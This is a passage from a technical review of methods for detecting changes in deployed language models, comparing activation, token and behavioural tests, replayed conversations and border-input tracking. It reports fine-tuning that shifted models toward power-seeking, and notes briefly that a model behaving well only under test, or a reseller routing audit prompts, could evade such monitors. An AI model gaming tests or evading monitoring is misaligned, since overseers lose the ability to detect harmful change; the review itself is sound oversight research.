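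The proposed alarm threshold is also lax. It assumes that unchanged activations spread evenly over all directions, which contradicts the premise that some are silent. With 100 silent directions out of 4,096, the threshold is about 2.4% of the total, although the expected value for an unchanged model is zero. One of the theorems is also wrong as stated. According to the theorem, leakage implies that the update changed the activations in every direction (a positive smallest eigenvalue), but the proof shows only that it changed them in at least one. An operator could still try the leakage measure with a threshold set by a null test on fresh text.

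### Comparing models that do not share an ancestor

All the direct comparisons above assume that dimension 1,415 represents roughly the same information in both models. This is usually true when one model is a quantised or fine-tuned version of the other, as Duan's quantisation results suggest. The assumption fails when a provider trains a new model from scratch, even with the same architecture, because a different random initialisation can put the same information in different dimensions.

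*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested whether probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same vector width. Probes trained on one model's activations performed no better than chance on the other's.

Relative representations avoid the problem by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. For anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the new coordinates are the angles

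$$R_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_j) \rVert}\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. If one model represents a text and an anchor as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another represents them as $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the raw vectors disagree but the angle is 90° in both. The number of coordinates equals the number of anchors, 300 or 600 in these experiments, so the models can differ in width and depth.

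Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the relative representations of one model and applied them unchanged to another. They chose the source model by how well its probes worked on other models for which they had labels. On average, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the original performance above chance, depending on the task. But the failures were severe. A transferred probe for whether a solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79. The activations contained the information, but it was arranged differently relative to the anchors.

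These experiments tested whether probes still work, and did not measure drift. To use the method for monitoring, an operator would send the same probe set and anchors to both models and compare the two tables of angles. Like CKA, the angles do not change if the whole space rotates, so they would miss the reversal in the two-dimensional refusal example. Joining the layers without rescaling them also gives the most weight to the layers with the longest vectors. For updates to an existing model, standardised raw activations are better. Relative representations are useful when a replacement shares no ancestor with the old model and raw coordinates cannot be compared.

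## Do outputs or activations give the better warning?

A few experiments have measured both outputs and activations on the same change, so their sensitivity and specificity can be compared. Sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the change has happened, and specificity is the probability of no alarm when it has not. Both depend on which kind of change the operator wants to detect. An alarm that goes off after every retraining is a perfect detector of change, but a poor detector of harmful change if most retraining is harmless.

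### Faults in serving a known model

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared tokens with activations as evidence that a provider runs a published model correctly. They served Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models with deliberate faults, collected about a million output tokens per configuration, and ran the finished texts through a trusted copy of the model. They also ran correct configurations on different GPUs to measure harmless variation.

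Their token test needs the random seed that the server used. Many servers draw a token by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each logit $z_i$ and picking the largest sum. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and work out which token $\hat t$ the server should have picked. If the server returned another token $t^*$, the score is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

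Suppose the sums are 2.35 for "New" and 2.30 for "Queens". If the server returns "Queens", that token scores 0.05, which rounding could explain. A token with a sum of 0.50 would score 1.85. Matching tokens score 0, and the test averages the scores of many tokens.

The activation test measures the distance between the provider's activation vectors and the trusted copy's. To save bandwidth, both sides first multiply each vector by the same random matrix, which reduces its thousands of numbers to 32 or fewer and roughly preserves the distances between vectors. The table gives the number of output tokens needed for near-perfect detection at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

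| Fault | Tokens needed, from the text | Tokens needed, from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 | 2–4 |
| Cached results for earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Not detectable |

The text is less informative because a small fault leaves more than 95% of the tokens unchanged, and those tokens don't reveal it. The activations differ slightly even at those positions. But a stored text produces the same activations at any temperature, so the activation test cannot detect a fault in how the server picks tokens, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. The token test's default score also failed to detect the change in temperature for the largest model (30 billion parameters) because differences between GPU types hid it, although the average log probability of the tokens still revealed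 it.

If a fault affects every request, it hardly matters to an operator with heavy traffic whether a test needs 2 tokens or 300 to detect it. The difference matters more when a fault affects only some requests. A test that needs thousands of tokens works only on batches of responses, while an activation test can check each response separately, so it could help find the 0.8% of requests that Anthropic's routing error first affected.

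### Is it the depth or the detail that helps?

These results compare activations with single tokens, the least detailed form of output, so they don't show that activations are better than next-token probabilities.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the strongest claim for activations. Parekh fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, 1% to 20% of it harmful, and scored each resulting model by the squared size of the change in its mid-network activations, after a sparse autoencoder had filtered out style-related features. The score separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly at 1% harmful data. Generated text showed no sign of contamination below 7.5%, even when Parekh exaggerated the difference between the old and new models.

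However, the text test had little power. A model failed only if more than 5% of its answers were harmful, which meant at least two harmful answers on the 30-prompt evaluation set. A model that gave harmful answers 3% of the time would have had a 77% chance of passing.

The same study did include probabilities in a separate test, where the task was to recognise harmful prompts by how differently the two models processed them. The KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions reached an AUC of 0.96, the same as the filtered activations, while the unfiltered distance between activations reached 0.88. Parekh reports no KL result for the contamination task, so the claim that no output-based method could match activations on that task remains untested. An operator who has the weights may gain more from using either probabilities or activations instead of sampled text than from choosing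 between the two.

### Training on known shares of harmful advice

Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured both behaviour and activations in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). He used two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned both with LoRA on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He used the 0% version, trained only on correct advice, as the reference, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

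The main behavioural test measured self-interest, meaning whether a model would decline resources or powers beyond what its task needed. It had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A second test had a parallel set of 30 questions on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third used 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Each model answered every prompt twice, and Llama 3.3 70B classified the answers as aligned or not. Kaplan computed confidence intervals by treating the 30 questions, rather than the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units.

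Comparing the two sets of answers from each model provided a null test. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the average difference between the two self-interest scores was 0.6 percentage points. Individual differences were typically about 3 points, but positive and negative ones partly cancelled in the average. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the noise came from the tested models, so asking more questions would have helped much more than improving the classifier.

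The minimum detectable drift on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. These differences come mainly from how often each model gave the aligned answer at the start. A yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 for a model that gives the aligned answer 95% of the time and 0.23 for Llama, which gave it 63% of the time. The harmful-request test, which has 35 single questions, had a minimum detectable drift of 11 to 23 points.

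| Measurement | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama (points) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
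| Power-seeking activations, Qwen (share of full shift) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The first three rows show the change in the share of aligned answers relative to the 0% version. At 75% harmful, Qwen's share changed by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was too little to detect. Scores from a second scorer, on a scale from 1 to 7, showed no change either. With reasoning off, the share changed by 30.4 points for the same weights.

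The activations were consistent with the answers given without reasoning. Kaplan measured them at one middle layer, using the trait directions and the 115 prompts of Nghiem and colleagues. In the 75% harmful version, the power-seeking reading was 71% of the way from its value in the 0% version to its value in the 100% version. An operator who tested only answers given with reasoning would have approved the 75% version despite this shift.

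Counting unfinished responses, unlike some other output measurements, would have revealed that someone had fine-tuned the model, and it requires no judge. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen almost never used up its 8,000-token limit before answering, while the 0% version did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the 100% version on 40%. But the count barely distinguished harmful training from harmless training.

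The choice of questions mattered too. With reasoning off, the 25% version's self-interest score changed by 4.7 points, which was within the noise, but that version gave harmful answers to 8% of 240 new medical questions, while the 0% version gave none. An average over many traits can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the overall score across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

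### Change without evidence of harm

In Kaplan's study, correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content then added, but it did not make the model's answers less aligned on self-interest. If both shifts are in the same direction, and the full effect of the harmful content is set to 1, the harmless version would read about 2 relative to the unmodified model and the 75% version about 2.7. An operator without the harmless version for comparison would see two large shifts and have little basis for calling one of them dangerous.

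Randomness in training also makes small shifts in the activation readings hard to detect. Two versions trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, and by 16% on power-seeking. The 20% reading at 25% harmful data therefore barely stands out from the variation between seeds. Resampling the 115 prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be much too narrow.

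At 7.5% harmful, four of the five traits that Kaplan tabulates had moved by less than the difference between two seeds. Harmlessness had moved by 23% of its full shift, compared with a 2% difference between seeds. This could be the kind of early sign Parekh describes, but one pair of training runs is not enough to establish a trait's noise floor, and harmlessness had the smallest full shift.

Parekh seems to contradict the finding about correct advice, because fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave no signal in that study (an AUC of about 0.5). Much of the disagreement is probably due to the studies' different reference models. Parekh compared each model's score with the scores of clean fine-tuned models, so any movement common to all fine-tuning would cancel out. Kaplan's factor of two describes the distance from the unmodified model, which would include that movement.

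### Do activations change earlier?

A signal inside the model might appear before the behaviour does. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with their seven-trait alarm, checking 24 training runs every 10 steps. In every run, the share of misaligned answers rose above their danger threshold of 6%. The alarm went off before this happened in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps.

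Nghiem and colleagues trained the predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers at the current checkpoint, so it is unlikely to warn far in advance. A perfect predictor would cross the threshold at the same time as the behaviour. An alarm trained to predict the rate 50 steps later might give more notice, but they did not test one. Their results support activations mainly as a lower-compute substitute for repeated behavioural tests.

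Checking activations takes much less computation than checking outputs. Kaplan's self-interest test has the model answer 180 prompts twice, with up to 8,000 tokens per answer, so one check of a reasoning model can take 2.9 million output tokens, plus the computation needed to classify the answers. Reading the activations takes one pass over 115 prompts and generates no text. But the activation alarm first had to be calibrated on 624 behaviourally scored checkpoints from 48 training runs. The calibration data also had to contain suitable examples of harm. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld both the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports dataset, the alarm missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

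### Why reasoning might hide the change

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change in Kaplan's 75% version. When he cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer, the change in self-interest was 20.9 points with no reasoning, 4.7 with 256 tokens and 4.4 with 4,096. In the 100% version, 256 tokens removed about half of a 39.8-point change, and longer reasoning removed little more.

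The model did not appear to reach harmful conclusions and then conceal them. Only six of 349 replies from the 75% version combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. This check is rough, because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers but not on reasoning.

Kaplan offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, so any reasoning phase would return it towards its earlier behaviour. To test this, he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. The change in the 75% version was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 with neither filler nor reasoning and 5 with real reasoning. This suggests that simply having a reasoning phase has some effect, although the difference between filler and nothing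 was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

Reasoning may also let the original safety training override the new inclination, which would explain why real reasoning hid more than filler did. The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect, since reasoning raised the 0% version from 84% to 97% aligned and so left less room for differences at the top of the scale. This cannot account for most of the result, because a 30-point change would still be visible. Training on the same harmful answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation directly, but nobody has reported that experiment.

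The study covers two small models and drift that Kaplan induced deliberately, so it does not show how often a provider's ordinary updates would cause such a gap. Most doses had one training run, and the evidence for the sudden change at 90% harmful comes from single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%. The comparisons with reasoning on used different server instances, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between them. The questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Those that looked more like tests did not show less drift, but a model that deliberately behaved well under testing could still defeat the method.

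### The reasoning setting is part of the system

Kaplan's results give a practical reason to write the distribution of outputs as $p(y \mid x, s)$, where $s$ is the reasoning setting. The same change in the weights can have a large effect under one setting and almost none under another, so a refusal rate or alignment score is incomplete unless the setting is reported with it.

Suppose a service runs the 75% version with reasoning on for 80% of its requests and off for the rest. Its average self-interest score would be $0.8 \times 1.2 + 0.2 \times 30.4 = 7.0$ points lower than with the 0% version. A test with reasoning on would understate this drop at 1.2 points, and a test with reasoning off would overstate it at 30.4.

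Changing the reasoning setting can itself cause drift. If an operator turned reasoning off to save money, the 0% version's share of aligned answers would fall from about 97% to 88%, and the 75% version's from about 95% to 57%. The weights would not change, and neither would activations measured on the prompt with reasoning off, so monitoring those activations would not reveal when users started to receive worse answers. It could only have shown beforehand that the weights contained a problem that turning reasoning off would expose.

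If an API lets users turn reasoning off, outsiders can use black-box tests to learn much of what the activations showed in this study. Otherwise, they can test the model only in the settings the API offers.

### When the requests change

Outputs have a longer record as a signal of input drift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) looked for the best way to detect a change in the images a classifier receives. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and altered the test set in ways that included adding noise to images, rotating them and removing examples of one class. They tested each alteration at several strengths and applied it to between 10% and 100% of the eligible images.

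Raw images are difficult to compare because they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the researchers first reduced each image to a few numbers. One method used the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to the ten classes. Others used principal components, random projections, or autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image. The researchers then compared the reduced images with a reference set using a two-sample test. For the class probabilities, the best choice was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They ran it separately on each of the ten probabilities and counted a difference only if at least one p-value was below 0.005, a threshold that allows for running ten tests.

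| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

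The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected. Class probabilities did best overall, and keeping only the predicted class lost much of the information. But none of the alternatives used the classifier's hidden layers, since the autoencoders and projections worked on the images. The study therefore shows that a trained classifier's output summarizes an image well, but it doesn't show whether outputs are better than activations.

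Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested both outputs and activations on the larger ImageNet collection. Their own method sets several confidence thresholds on reference images and checks whether the share of new images above each threshold falls too low. They report that this output-based method was more powerful overall than tests on either class probabilities or the network's embeddings, and much faster to run.

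Confidence works less well when only the mix of requests changes. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, used small language models, including Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, to choose among fixed options such as the topic of a news article. They made some topics 10 or 100 times as common as others. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed these shifts, while a chi-squared test on the predicted topics caught 95% to 99% of them. The test compares the observed count $O_c$ of each topic in a window of 50 articles with its expected count $E_c$:

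$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{(O_c - E_c)^2}{E_c}$$

If four topics are equally common, the expected count for each in a sample of 50 is 12.5. Counts of 30, 10, 6 and 4 give a chi-squared value of 34, far above the usual 5% threshold of 7.8.

The embedding detector measured how far each article was from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. This distance hardly changes when the share of sports articles rises, because each sports article is still about as close to its neighbours as before. A test that compares the whole distribution of embeddings, such as MMD, could detect a change in the mix, so the failure was due to the distance measure rather than to activations in general.

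Detecting input drift does not show whether it is harmful, whichever signal the operator uses. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found a difference even between MNIST's standard training and test images, partly because the sixes slant differently, but the difference did not harm the classifier. Conversely, Shi and colleagues found that changes in code syntax cut code models' classification accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7%, yet every detector they tried had an AUC below 0.59. AUC measures how well a detector separates individual inputs, and a signal too weak to flag one bad input can still reveal a change in traffic. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 would correspond to a difference in means of 0.32 standard deviations, which a comparison of two windows of about 150 inputs each would detect with 80% power.

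### Matching the signal to the question

| Question | Most suitable signal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model's computation changed? | Activations or full next-token distributions on stored text | Responds to harmless changes too |
| Does the server pick tokens correctly? | Generated tokens, scored by a reference model | Can need thousands of tokens |
| Do users get different answers? | Scored answers under the reasoning settings they use | Misses changes of a few points |
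| Did fine-tuning teach something harmful? | Answers with reasoning off, and activations compared with a harmless fine-tune | Requires an extra training run |
| Has the mix of requests changed? | Counts of predicted categories | A change in the model can alter the counts too |

Activations give a better warning than answers that the computation has changed, and full next-token distributions are probably just as good. Answers are better evidence of how the change affects users. An alarm that also flags harmless changes can still reduce behavioural testing if most checks find no change. Suppose a service changes 12 times a year, once harmfully, and its operator checks it every day. An activation alarm that caught every change and raised no false alarms on unchanged days would trigger 12 rounds of behavioural tests instead of 365. During fine-tuning, every checkpoint differs from the one before,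 so the same alarm would trigger tests every time without the kind of calibration that Nghiem and colleagues used.

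## Which prompts should be used for the comparison?

A change in a model can be obvious on some prompts but invisible on others. For example, Kaplan's version trained on 25% harmful advice changed clearly on medical questions but not on questions about self-interest. An operator can send a fixed set of test prompts, replay a stored sample of past requests, or measure live traffic.

| Source of prompts | Held constant | Cannot show | How it becomes outdated |
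|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe set | Every prompt | Input drift, or changes on requests unlike the probes | Usage moves on, answers reach a ceiling, or probes leak into training data |
| Replayed requests | The requests and any earlier turns | Input drift since the sample, very rare failures, and users' reactions to new answers | The sample ages as usage changes |
| Live traffic | Nothing | Whether the requests or the model changed | The current window stays up to date, but the reference window ages |

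### Fixed probes and replayed requests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of prompts that covers core workflows and past failures. The operator reruns it whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieved documents or their ranking changes. Providers can change a model without notice, so the operator should also run the set on a schedule.

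Because the prompts stay the same, a dishonest provider can learn to recognise them. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller could inspect prompts and send only the likely audit questions to the advertised model. Replacing one of the five prompts in their audit would require collecting 1,000 new reference responses.

Replayed requests are much harder to tell from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested replay on the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, replay did not clearly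 predict better than a forecast that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. Replay was more accurate than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The earlier turns of a replayed conversation still contain the old model's replies, so replay doesn't show how users would have responded to the new model. The sample also has to be large to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

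Replay is harder when the model uses tools, such as web search or a file editor. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the recorded tool results. This keeps the results constant, but if the new model makes a different call, no recorded result exists for it. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent plausible results. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access.

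Stored requests seem to stay representative for longer in ordinary conversation than in newer uses. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five recent OpenAI models. 95% of the predicted misbehaviour rates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in production. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect that a failure's rate has doubled. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools. Comparing two models on the same old requests removes some of this error. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

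### Separating a change in requests from a change in the model

Live traffic covers what people ask now, but its statistics change for many reasons. In the OpenAI data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

In the refusal example at the start, the overall rate was 4.8% in January and again in March, although both the mix of requests and the model had changed. With $r(m, d)$ for the rate when model $m$ answers the requests of period $d$, the change in live traffic splits into two factors:

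$$\frac{r(\text{new}, \text{new})}{r(\text{old}, \text{old})} = \frac{r(\text{new}, \text{old})}{r(\text{old}, \text{old})} \times \frac{r(\text{new}, \text{new})}{r(\text{new}, \text{old})}$$

The first factor measures model drift on the old requests, and the second measures input drift under the new model. The March model would refuse $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 1.2\%$ of January's requests. The factors are therefore $1.2/4.8 = 1/4$ and $4.8/1.2 = 4$, and their product is 1.

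Replaying January's requests to the March model measures $r(\text{new}, \text{old})$ directly. Williams and colleagues isolated the second factor, the change in requests, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found that it altered no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Their largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the production system. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2. An operator can check for such errors by replaying old requests to the old model, which should reproduce the rates in the old logs.

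If replay is impossible, for example because the operator may not store conversations, the operator can estimate the same quantity from summary counts by matching on request type. Weighting each type's March refusal rate by its January share again gives 1.2%. The operator can also reweight January to match March, by weighting each programming request by $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$ and each medical request by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. The old model's rate is then 13.2%, compared with 4.8% for the new one.

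Weighting costs precision. In a January sample of 1,000 requests, the 100 medical ones now carry 40% of the weight. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.67^2 + 100 \times 4^2} \approx 500$$

so half of the sample's information is lost. A type that never occurred in January cannot be compared at all.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, extend matching to contexts that do not fall into neat categories, such as the time of day or a list of topic probabilities. With $S$ for the measurement and $C$ for the context, their null hypothesis is

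$$P_{\text{ref}}(S \mid C = c) = P_{\text{cur}}(S \mid C = c)$$

for every context $c$ that occurs in the current window. They set aside a portion of the current contexts, for example a quarter. For each of these they compute an MMD in which only measurements with similar contexts count heavily, and then they average the results.

An ordinary permutation test fails here because shuffling the window labels breaks the link between context and window. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate the probability that an item with a given context belongs to the current window, and redraw the labels with that probability. If 100 of 1,000 January requests and 400 of 1,000 March requests are medical, and the rest are about programming, each shuffle labels a medical request "current" with probability $400/500 = 0.8$ and a programming request with probability $600/1500 = 0.4$. The shuffled data have the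 same difference in mix as the real data, so only some other difference between the windows can trigger an alarm.

In their simulations, even a slight narrowing of the contexts made a standard MMD test raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept to its intended rate. They also tried drawing a subsample of the reference with the same mix of contexts as the current window. This worked with one simple context but not with photographs in six groups, where the context was a classifier's six output probabilities. The context-aware test was more powerful than the standard one when one or two of the six groups had changed, but not when three or more had. They did not test language models.

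Matching prompts by type corrects only for changes in the mix of types. If medical questions become harder, the refusal rate for that type can rise even if the model hasn't drifted. A fixed classifier should assign the types from the request alone. An operator who grouped conversations by response length would mistake an update that lengthens answers for a change in the mix of requests. Model drift can also change the requests, because when a new model refuses more often, people rephrase their questions and try again.

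A test on requests and responses together can detect both kinds of drift, but an alarm does not show which one occurred. Irrelevant columns can also set off the test. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran five such tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. One test, which checked each column separately, raised an alarm in every window, whether or not there was drift, because columns that behave like ID numbers differed between the samples. For the same reason, a live comparison should exclude request numbers and timestamps.

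### Prompts chosen for sensitivity

The best prompts for detecting whether a model has changed at all can look nothing like ordinary requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that single-token prompts were almost as good as longer ones for logprob tracking. Users who can see only the output text can do nearly as well with border inputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues explain mathematically why border inputs are sensitive to change.

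Suppose an update moves the model's weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $h$. The matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) holds the derivatives of the first token's probabilities with respect to the weights, so $Jh$ is the rate at which those probabilities change. The matrix $F$ is the covariance of one sampled token, which describes the noise from sampling. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is

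$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^\top J^\top F^{-1} J h = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J_z^\top\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The second form follows from the softmax function. It replaces $J$ with $J_z$, the derivatives of the logits, and $\Sigma(p)$ is the covariance of the output over the whole vocabulary. The second form equals $1/T^2$ times the variance of the logits' movement across tokens drawn from the model. If every logit rises by the same amount, this variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. With $n$ samples, the best possible test at the 5% level reaches 80% power when $n\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is about 6.2.

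Lowering the temperature increases the factor $1/T^2$ but also concentrates probability on the leading token. If there is a single leader, the probability of any other token falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is how far its logit is below the leader's. This fall outweighs the growth of $1/T^2$, so the ratio tends to zero. If $k$ tokens tie for first place, the probability of each approaches $1/k$. The variance then approaches a positive value while $1/T^2$ keeps growing, so the ratio tends to infinity. The only exception is an update that moves all the tied logits equally, which almost never happens with a random change in the weights.

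With two tokens, the squared ratio for the whole update simplifies to $p(1-p)\,d^2/T^2$, where $d$ is the change in the difference between their logits. The table shows an update with $d = 0.01$, first for two tokens with equal logits and then for two whose logits start 1 apart. The sample sizes give 80% power at the 5% significance level if the tester knows the old probabilities exactly.

| Temperature | Tied: probability of token A | Tied: samples needed | Gap of 1: probability of token A | Gap of 1: samples needed |
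|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 250,000 | 73.1% → 73.3% | 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 2,500 | 99.9955% → 99.9959% | 14 million |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 25 | 100% → 100% | More than $10^{40}$ |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are almost equally useful. At temperature 0.01, 25 samples of the border input are enough, but no practical number of samples of the other prompt would be enough.

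### Finding and using border inputs

Two real-valued logits should almost never tie exactly. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observe to rounding, which can give two nearby logits the same value, and to numerical variation between runs. To find prompts that produce these ties, their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature, usually zero. It keeps the prompts whose first output token varies across the three runs.

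Sampling an evenly tied prompt three times reveals the tie 75% of the time. If 5% of the candidates are border inputs, finding one takes about 79 requests with three samples per candidate, 80 with two and 90 with four. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and three more times at each later check.

The simplest detection rule is to raise an alarm when a token appears in one sample but not in the other. This rule needs more than three samples per check. If a prompt has two equally likely output tokens and the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all be the same token 25% of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.75^5 = 76\%$. Eight samples per prompt would reduce this to about 4%.

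In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead computed the total variation between the reference and new samples for each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. For an evenly tied prompt, three identical tokens give a total variation of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If an update breaks all five ties, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts give three identical tokens, which has a probability of $0.25^5$, or 0.1%. Spreading the samples over several prompts also helps because an update may leave some ties nearly intact. Five prompts sampled 10 times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

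The researchers tested B3IT on an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark, which contains altered copies of nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Between 0.5% and 6% of the random prompts were border inputs, depending on the model. With five prompts and three samples each, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the only change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

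A search of 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models, found at least one border input at 73% of them with 1,000 candidate prompts and at 76% with 2,000. Including endpoints that reason before answering, and reading the first word of the reasoning, raised the share to 78%. The endpoints were inexpensive, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, but an earlier search also found dozens of border inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The method failed at two endpoints because they hid the reasoning.

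The team began continuous monitoring before this search, using a separate list of 93 endpoints. It checked 53 of them once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these was the switch to a larger Mistral model that Together AI announced. The rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the logprob study. The two studies covered different endpoints and set different thresholds, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes have become more frequent.

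Many endpoints behaved differently at temperature zero than at temperatures just above it, possibly because their software treats zero as a special case. Sampling theory explains the results at zero less well, since only numerical noise can produce different tokens there. That noise depends partly on server load, so a busy period might change the token shares even if the model hasn't changed. The reference samples should therefore cover different times of day.

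Border inputs also stop working after an alarm, because the update that triggers it breaks the tie. A border input for one model is seldom a border input for its replacement. The odds that a prompt was a border input at one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was also one at another provider's endpoint for the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint served a different model. The operator therefore has to search for new border inputs after each confirmed change, and a search cost less than half a cent per endpoint in this study.

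### Prompts chosen to represent use

To find out whether a change affects users, the operator needs prompts that cover what users do with the model, and a separate score for each kind of task. If one of ten equally common tasks gets 20 points worse and the others stay the same, the overall score falls by only 2 points.

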